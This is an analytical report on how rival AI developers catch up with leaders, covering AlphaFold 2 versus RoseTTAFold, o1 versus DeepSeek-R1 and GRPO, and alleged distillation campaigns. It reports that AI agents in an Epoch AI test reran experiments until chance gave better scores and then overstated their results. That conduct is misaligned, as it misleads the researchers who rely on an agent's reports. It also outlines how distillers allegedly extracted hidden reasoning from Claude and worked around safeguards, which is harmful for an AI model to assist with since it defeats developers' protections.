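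These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of closed developers. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Still, the Transformer is a good example of a method that took little compute to invent but a lot to use fully. Once Google had published it, a developer with little compute could know everything about it and still get much less from it than one with a lot.

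### How much secrecy slows a rival

A developer whose budget never grows still improves over time, because chips get cheaper and it can adopt methods that others publish. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe this with two yearly growth factors, g_h for hardware and g_a for shared progress in methods and data. If a capability now takes k times as much compute as the developer can afford, the time until it can afford the capability is:

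t = ln(k) / ln(g_h × g_a)

If leaders keep their methods secret, g_a is smaller and the wait is longer. Barnett cites estimates that chips give about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, and that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3. With these numbers, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would wait this long:

| Progress in methods that reaches the rival | g_a | Years |
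|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 | 1.7 |
| Half (on a logarithmic scale) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| None | 1 | 8.8 |

The middle row may be the most realistic. Mertens and colleagues found that developers' own methods and shared progress contributed about equally to shrinking the smallest models that could reach a given score, though Minitron's uncounted compute inflates the developers' part. If an even split is right, secrecy would delay a match by about a year. The last row assumes that the rival also invents nothing itself, which is unlikely for a serious developer. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods could slow poorer developers substantially, but that they would eventually catch up on tests with a maximum score as long as some progress is shared.

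A leader whose compute grows faster than a rival's can stay ahead indefinitely on measures with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The rival can therefore match one capability after another without ever catching up overall. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, though the strongest programs may keep improving with more compute.

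## How rivals caught up with AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o1

Rivals have closed two leads that once looked formidable, and enough is public about both to see what the rivals had been missing. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than any other program, and an academic group came close about seven months later. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, the first reasoning model, and DeepSeek matched it on several tests in about four months.

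### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, research groups test their methods of predicting these shapes in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes aren't yet public. The first AlphaFold won in 2018. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 by a much larger margin, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of methods for drug discovery.

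DeepMind did not publish its method at the time, but it described the design in outline at the contest's conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that outsiders learned there:

- The network read the sequences of related proteins directly, instead of statistics calculated from them.
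- It used attention, the mechanism at the heart of the Transformer, to relate amino acids that are far apart in the chain.
- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids.
- It then refined the positions of the atoms themselves, using a kind of network that treats a rotated protein as the same protein.
- Training adjusted all these parts together, working back from errors in the final positions.

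According to Epoch AI, outsiders still didn't know AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, the measures of error DeepMind used in training, or its other training innovations.

Baek's group at the University of Washington was well placed to use the outline because it had come second in the contest. The group tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. Its first version had two tracks and did considerably better than its contest entry. The group then added a third track for positions in space, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. As the group understood it, AlphaFold 2 dealt with positions only after it had finished with sequences and distances. The third track improved accuracy with the same training data, so the group had found a useful design of its own while trying to work out DeepMind's.

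By mid-May 2021 the new program, RoseTTAFold, was running on a public testing service. Over the next five weeks it beat the service's other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. The group therefore had a strong working system less than six months after the contest, although the paper didn't come out until 15 July.

RoseTTAFold was still clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2% on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, according to scores Epoch AI read off a chart in the paper. Baek and colleagues couldn't say which of several differences was responsible. Their chips had too little memory for larger models, and they had to train on pieces of large proteins. They may also have chosen a worse architecture or measure of error. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on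 a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip once it had found the related sequences. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore come from the compute used for each prediction rather than from how well either group trained its model.

In November 2020, the main thing the other groups lacked was know-how. A large university group could afford the training run. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP and that RoseTTAFold, which trained on 64 chips for four weeks, took about half as much. The main training data, a database of known protein structures, was public. DeepMind may have spent much more on experiments, but the final model was cheap enough to train that a rival who knew the method could have built something similar.

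DeepMind published the full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, together with the trained parameters and the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. A team led from Columbia University wrote its own training code, trained a model called OpenFold from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It released the trained model in mid-2022, about a year after DeepMind's paper. The team also had newer chips than Baek's group, so the detailed description may not fully explain how it closed the remaining gap. But it did not have to guess the architecture or the measures of error, guesswork that had occupied the Washington group for months.

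### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it released a preview and published scores for a stronger version. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems in a long chain of thought, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. It did not describe the algorithm or the rewards.

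This left rivals with several plausible methods. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, mention models that score each step of the reasoning, searches through many possible continuations, and earlier forms of reinforcement learning. None of these efforts had matched o1's general reasoning. DeepSeek tried step-by-step scoring and tree search too, without success. What worked was simpler. DeepSeek first used it to train a model called R1-Zero:

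1. Start with a pretrained model, in this case DeepSeek-V3-Base.
2. Give it a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single final answer or a programming task with test cases. Tell it to write out its reasoning first and then its answer.
3. Have it make a whole group of attempts at the same problem.
4. Check each answer automatically. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
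5. Compare each attempt with the rest of its group. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
6. Adjust the model's weights so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit keeps each adjustment small, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference version.
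7. Repeat with new problems for thousands of steps.

Suppose the model gets four of 16 attempts right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model. DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Older methods usually train a second model, often about as big as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of compute.

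During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though nobody had shown it how to reason. Its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its earlier steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then retrained the base model on good answers from that stage and on other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The results below are DeepSeek's.

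| Test | o1, September 2024 version | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.4% | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.3% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,843 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1 also scored slightly higher than the December version of o1 on AIME, but slightly lower on science and general knowledge. In software engineering it was only a little better than the model it started from. Software engineering tests take a long time to run, so DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on that kind of work. R1 therefore matched o1 most closely where a computer could check answers quickly.

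R1 was probably a reproduction of o1 in most respects. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, and the large rise in R1-Zero's scores came from training with automatic checks of its own attempts. However, R1's base model had learned from web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include them deliberately.

Several other developers released reasoning models shortly before or after DeepSeek. Alibaba previewed QwQ in November 2024, the same month as an early preview of R1. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, on the same day as R1. xAI and Anthropic followed in February. The models varied widely in quality, but within six months of o1, at least six other companies had shown they could train a model to reason at length.

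### What the tenfold difference in compute means

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10^25, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

Because of that assumption, the estimates are almost no help in judging which company used less compute to teach its model to reason. The figure for o1 is essentially the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Most of the figure for R1 is the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). The tenfold difference is mainly a difference in pretraining compute between the two base models.

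A company that already had a good base model could therefore add reasoning for much less than the total suggests, but this was harder with a weaker base model. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the result scored only 47% on AIME, compared with 71% for R1-Zero. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success partly to the large amount of mathematics and code in the base model's training data, which helped the model produce some correct attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. Rivals therefore needed good pretraining as well as the new post-training method.

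### What DeepSeek's paper left out

R1's paper gave the field a method that worked, and the model's parameters were free to download, but the training was still difficult to reproduce. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complained in *DAPO* that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both "concealed" key technical details. The team, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, cited seven other studies that had met similar difficulties.

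The researchers first applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek had used in its smaller experiment. It scored 30% on AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. They then looked for what was going wrong and added one correction after another.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + Ignore attempts that run out of space | 36% |
| + Let unlikely words become more likely faster | 38% |
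| + Penalise very long attempts gradually | 41% |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + Use only problems with both right and wrong attempts | 50% |
| DeepSeek's result with the same base model | 47% |

Two of the corrections concern length. The plain method treats any attempt that reaches the maximum length as a failure, which punishes the model for good reasoning that was merely too long. The team first excluded these attempts from training, then introduced a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

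The change for unlikely words is just as easy to overlook. GRPO usually lets a word's probability rise by a factor of at most 1.2 at a time. This hardly affects a word with a probability of 90%, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The model therefore favours what it already tends to write, its attempts become nearly identical, and it stops finding better ones. The team raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

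GRPO also averages within each attempt before averaging across the group, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt. As a result, the model learns too little from good long reasoning and isn't corrected enough for long stretches of gibberish. Weighting all tokens equally fixes this. The change raised the score by only one point, but the researchers kept it because it made training more stable.

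The largest gain came from filtering the training problems. If the model solves a problem on every attempt or on none, every advantage is zero and the problem is useless for training. Such problems become more common as the model improves. The team generated extra attempts and discarded such problems until each batch contained only useful ones. The final system beat DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps, although each step needed more attempts.

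The individual gains are imprecise because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and a technique's effect might depend on when the researchers added it. But the first comparison is unusually informative about know-how, because both teams started from the same base model and used an algorithm with the same name. More compute is an unlikely explanation for the 17 points, since the improved method needed fewer steps than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's private training problems may have helped it, but Yu and colleagues reached 50% with 17,000 problems of their own.

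DeepSeek seems to have known about at least one of these points. The first version of its paper included the limit on probabilities in an equation but gave no value for it. In the later version, Guo and colleagues credit one researcher with proposing a large limit to improve GRPO and two others with helping to show that it mattered. They also report that PPO, an older algorithm, did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when one setting had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when they changed it to 1.0. A rival that tried PPO with the usual value might have concluded that the algorithm itself was no good.

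The missing details delayed people only briefly. Yu and colleagues published their system, code and data on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. Anyone could then use the corrections without rediscovering them, though the team warned that small changes in data or settings can still have large and unexpected effects. The tacit knowledge that mattered to the laser builders may therefore still matter somewhat here.

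Published methods have continued to change, so a rival that had perfected R1's recipe by the end of 2025 would soon have had something new to learn. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced a new approach in January 2026. The developer trains about six specialist models on different subjects, then trains one model to learn from all of them. Nvidia used the same approach for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, with more than ten specialists and two rounds.

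### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI suggests that breakthroughs spread partly through a "four minute mile" effect, in which one AI company makes a breakthrough and others realise that they can do it too and put much more effort into it. The name refers to Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy ran an even faster one 46 days later. In the popular version of the story, other runners had thought it impossible until Bannister did it.

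The effect can occur even if rivals already considered the capability one promising idea among many. Suppose a developer can run 100 experiments a month and has 12 directions to explore, one of which will produce a new capability once it has received 100 experiments. If the developer divides its effort equally, it needs a year. If a competitor's announcement rules out all but three directions, it needs three months. If a paper then shows which of the three works, it needs one month. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an announcement alone can save a developer most of its time without revealing any technical details.

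Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was worth a large investment, but they still had to find out whether they also needed step-by-step scoring or search. DeepSeek's R1 paper answered much of that question. DeepMind revealed more about AlphaFold 2 in 2020, because the five features it described gave rivals a partial design as well as proof that the problem could be solved.

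A demonstration most helps rivals that already have the skills and equipment. It doesn't explain why R1-Zero did so much better than the smaller model DeepSeek trained the same way, or why plain GRPO fell 17 points short, because in both cases the researchers already knew the goal was achievable.

### Ignorant or nearly there

Landy had already run the mile in about four minutes and two seconds several times before Bannister's race, so he might have broken four minutes that summer anyway. Similarly, AI developers that catch up quickly may have learned something crucial from the leader, or they may have been about to succeed on their own.

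A rival's work before the announcement is the best guide to how far behind it was. DeepSeek had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. When o1-preview came out, DeepSeek also had a strong base model almost ready. It mainly seems to have lacked the knowledge that training with automatic checks alone could produce long, careful reasoning, and perhaps the confidence to spend heavily on trying. That gap in know-how was real but small compared with what DeepSeek already knew.

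Anthropic may have been closer still. Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Two weeks is too short to learn a new field, so if the story is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed. Yet it didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so it looked five months behind, judging by its products. Ho also points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its true lead may have been longer than two weeks.

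Baek's group was missing more. Its 2020 contest entry used an older design, and it started exploring the new features only after DeepMind's talk. In the two years after DeepMind won the previous contest in 2018, no other group produced a method as good as AlphaFold 2. Once the talk had outlined the method, Baek's group came close in under six months. Attention networks were becoming more common anyway, so the outline may not explain the whole difference in speed. Still, it is hard to believe that the group would have had RoseTTAFold by May 2021 if DeepMind had stayed silent.

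These rivals didn't know particular things but were very good at the rest of the work. People who infer from a lead that competitors are clueless tend to overlook this. When a rival catches up quickly, that is strong evidence that whatever it lacked was easy to pick up, but weak evidence about whether it would have succeeded alone.

The two cases also favoured the rivals, because both leaders revealed something useful and both capabilities had clear tests that rivals could use to measure their progress. Someone who relied only on these cases would underestimate how long a lead can last when the leader says little, or when nobody can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

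### Can experiments replace a missing method?

A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 bears on how hard it is to find a method nobody has pointed out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked both agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently done so with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

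Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Sol seems to have arrived at its method by copying older ones it had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't help. When they stopped making progress, both agents reran almost identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Their write-ups then made the results look better and more original than they were.

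Knowing about the method didn't let the agents match the original work's score. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score of the agents by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. Those who tried to reproduce R1 had similarly failed to get the full benefit of a method from its description.

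A second test, by the AI company Prime Intellect, had more mixed results. Agents had to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other agents, but their best ideas resembled ones already in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. Agents seem to be better at improving and combining known techniques than at inventing new ones. Even this may overstate their ability, since *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most such tests cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

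Epoch AI's result is at best suggestive evidence about human laboratories. It covers one method, and the test had no comparison group of human researchers who also hadn't seen SDPO. SDPO's inventors can't serve as that group because they are by definition a team that succeeded, and many other competent teams might also have found nothing with the same budget. A rival developer also has far more than a few thousand dollars' worth of chip time, and its staff can talk to people elsewhere, follow rumours and spend months on an idea.

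If agents could turn chip time into new training methods on their own, a rich rival could replace missing know-how without recruits or leaks, but the test makes this look unpromising for now. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speedup is compatible with this result, because agents can save researchers much work without choosing the right idea. A rival in late 2026 still needs people who can tell a promising result from a lucky one, and its agents may make that harder by reporting lucky results as discoveries.

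## What it shows when a rival catches up by training on the leader's outputs

A rival can sometimes avoid searching for a method, the task at which Epoch AI's agents failed. If the leader sells access to its model, the rival can send it thousands of problems, save the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. The rival may then match a capability without learning how the leader created it.

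People in the field call this distillation. In the original, narrower sense, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the words the larger model produced, so they work roughly as follows:

1. Write many problems that call for the skill.
2. Send them to the leader's model and save its answers, with its reasoning if they can get it.
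3. Discard answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train a pretrained model of their own to predict the remaining answers word by word.

Every serious developer knows how to do the fourth step. For o1, OpenAI had to discover a way of training that produces good long reasoning. A distiller doesn't need that discovery, because its model can learn from the reasoning already in the leader's answers.

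A rival can also use the leader's model to write practice tasks or to grade its own model's attempts. The rival's model then improves by trial and error, which looks like independent training from outside even though the tasks or grades come from the leader's model.

### What Anthropic says its rivals did

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts.

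Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

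A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and added Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Exchanges (February report) | Exchanges (September report) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Agentic tasks, coding, vision |
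| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, hacking |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days | Coding sessions |

SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A developer can therefore train on a leader's outputs without ever opening an account.

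These counts are a poor measure of how much the companies learned. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their models' work, and kept at least some of those answers for training. The think tank SCSP's report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* also cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts Anthropic published up to June.

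Even perfect logs would show only who sent the requests. To find out how much the answers helped the rival's model, someone would have to train it again without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on AI chips. In February it argued that Chinese developers' fast progress depended "in significant part" on copying and so didn't prove the controls ineffective.

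### The replies and the later accusations

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had also not replied to an inquiry from the Chinese newspaper Global Times about a similar accusation in June. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common throughout the industry.

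In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory describing distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy.

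The agencies also say DeepSeek used distillation to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek says any answers from OpenAI's models in its training data came from ordinary web pages. If the agencies are right, R1 was less of a reproduction of o1 than it seemed. Copied answers may have made the base model easier to improve, but they don't by themselves explain how much R1-Zero gained from practising on its own attempts.

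The argument over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge what copying contributed. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, the month after Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 in one set of coding tests. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, according to SCSP. Within a week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026).

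Copying Fable could explain only part of K3's performance, because less than seven weeks passed between the two releases. Moonshot must have started pretraining K3 before it could use Fable, so Fable's answers could have helped only in post-training. Anthropic's September report also casts some doubt on the accusation, because the only distillation case it mentions that involved Fable or a Mythos model was an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. But Moonshot had allegedly been collecting answers from older Claude models for months, and it could have used those to train K3 too.

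In response to the accusation about K3, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Distillation in general is widespread, since developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the allegation is that Moonshot copied a competitor's model without permission.

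### How much capability the answers carry

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence when it distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total, according to Epoch AI. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
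|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

When DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning to train the same 32-billion-parameter base model on its own attempts, the model scored only 47% on AIME, about 26 points lower than when it was trained on R1's answers. If two companies had each used one of these methods, someone who saw only their scores would have concluded that the one that used R1's answers knew more about teaching models to reason, even though that company might have known nothing about it.

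Copying also took little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a five-thousandth of R1's total training compute, although it excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model.

The smaller models learned less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME, where the problems are harder. It did only somewhat better than guessing on the science test, which has four options per question. The size column lists only the parameters R1 uses for each token, so it understates how much bigger R1 is than the other models.

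A rival that collects answers from a leader's model may end up with far more data than DeepSeek used. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. He multiplied at least 10 million exchanges by 10,000 tokens each, a length suggested by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models. Lambert thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length, and MiniMax may have discarded much of what it collected.

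### Why copying probably doesn't close a tenfold gap

Ho guesses that distillation reduces a gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close a tenfold one. The Qwen results alone would suggest a bigger effect. The distilled models needed a hundredth or less of the pretraining compute that ordinary models needed to reach a given score on MATH. But on GPQA Diamond the saving was only severalfold, and Ho suspects that results on a few chosen tests exaggerate the general benefit.

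Ho therefore looked for models that had kept a wide range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size using a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so Ho treats a sixfold saving from distillation as an upper limit for this case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first example measures savings in data and the second measures savings in parameters. Neither converts directly into compute, so Epoch AI presents the severalfold figure as a weak guess.

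Suppose training on the leader's outputs multiplies a rival's effective compute by four. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then perform as if it had two fifths. If the leader scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, copying would raise an otherwise equal rival's score from about 64% to about 74%, based on Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects scores on that test. That would close more than half of the gap, and the rival could look almost level with the leader, since differences of a few points are common on the test.

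A rival's gain from distillation may be narrower than it looks. Ho warns that developers can tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and that OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Anthropic, however, says its own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. It gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Both could be right if reasoning transfers widely and factual knowledge doesn't.

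A rival will probably also need its own reinforcement learning, a point Ho takes from Lambert. Imitation works best in situations like those in the examples the model was trained on. In a long task, such as repairing a large program, the copying model soon makes a mistake the leader's model wouldn't have made, and it has no example of what to do next. It learns to recover through practice, which reinforcement learning provides. The rival has to build the environments and graders for this and run the training itself. A match on long agentic tasks is therefore better evidence of the rival's know-how than a match on short mathematics problems.

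The accused companies' spending on compute also suggests that copying replaces only some of the work. MiniMax, for example, spent most of its R&D compute budget on things other than final training runs. Some of that may have gone to processing Claude's answers, but the company was evidently still paying for a good deal of other development. This fits poorly with the security agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, though a method can matter a great deal without using much compute.

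The definition of distillation does not cover another kind of help. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments and to do research on model architectures. A developer that did only this could truthfully say it had never trained on a leader's outputs. If it then matched the leader's capability, the result would count as a reproduction, even though some of the expertise came from the leader's product.

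### A quick match can hide missing know-how

When rivals can train on the leader's outputs, a quick match is only weak evidence that they know how to build the capability themselves. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival with that knowledge has an 80% chance of matching the capability within six months, and a rival without it has a 60% chance of doing so through distillation. If an observer starts with even odds on which kind of rival this is, a match shifts the odds only to 4 to 3 in favour of the rival with the knowledge. Without access to the leader's outputs, the second rival's chance might be 10%, and the same match would shift the odds to 8 to 1.

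Copying also doesn't show that a rival was incapable of anything else. DeepSeek invented the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, and other developers adopted some of its methods. A company may copy because it is cheaper than repeating work it could do itself. Proof of distillation removes a reason to credit the rival with know-how but leaves open whether it has any.

### What a delay means when the leader restricts access

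Leaders can slow copying by withholding a model, limiting it to selected customers, or hiding the most useful part of its output. Suppose a rival needs four months to copy a capability once it has access to the model, and twelve to build it independently. If the leader releases the model at once, the rival catches up in four months. If the leader announces the capability but withholds the model for six months, a rival with the same skill takes ten months. If the leader withholds the model for a year, that rival takes twelve months, because it builds the capability independently before it can copy it.

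The usual lag of open-weight models is therefore a misleading standard for a capability that outsiders can't use, because most measurements of that lag come from models whose developers could query the leaders' systems. In the earlier calculation, which used a six-month median for ordinary lag, the probability of ordinary lag fell from 60% to 37% after a year without a match. If the lack of access raised that median to 12 months and nothing else changed, the probability would fall only to 54%. An observer who ignored the restriction would be too quick to blame missing know-how or high cost.

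Developers have recently added more obstacles to training on their models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their models' full reasoning, which is valuable for training. Anthropic returns a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning in new conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign against its own models, in which the operators extracted hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption.

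OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but published no technical evidence. If each prompt produced one example, the operators got about 2% as many examples in those two days as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

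OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that let users decrypt reasoning in another conversation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of making Claude reveal its reasoning. It also asks some suspicious users to prove their identity.

Restricting one model may simply lead a rival to use another. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Z.ai then wrote hacking challenges based on public lists of software flaws, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Soon afterwards, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

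Only selected users had access to Mythos itself, and Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil the model, so GLM-5.3's skills probably didn't come directly from Mythos's answers. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, Z.ai didn't develop them entirely on its own either.

### How to tell copying from know-how

The best evidence that a rival has its own know-how is that it matched a model it couldn't have copied, because the leader had not yet released the model or had given access to only a few trusted customers. The rival must also have had no suitable substitute to copy, and Z.ai's case shows that this is hard to establish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's nearly simultaneous results in late 2026 meet the first condition well, since neither company had time to learn from the other's announcement.

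A rival can also publish its training data and checkpoints, though few developers are likely to release that much. Outsiders could see whether the capability appeared while the model practiced on its own attempts or after it trained on somebody else's answers. They could also repeat the run without the suspect data. The drop in the score would show how much those answers had contributed, and a small drop would suggest that the rival could have managed without them.

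Tests on unfamiliar material are easier to arrange. A model whose developer copied the leader's answers to typical benchmark problems should do worse on private tests, especially on long tasks and obscure facts. A weak result is only suggestive, because a developer that trained its model independently may also have focused on the public tests.

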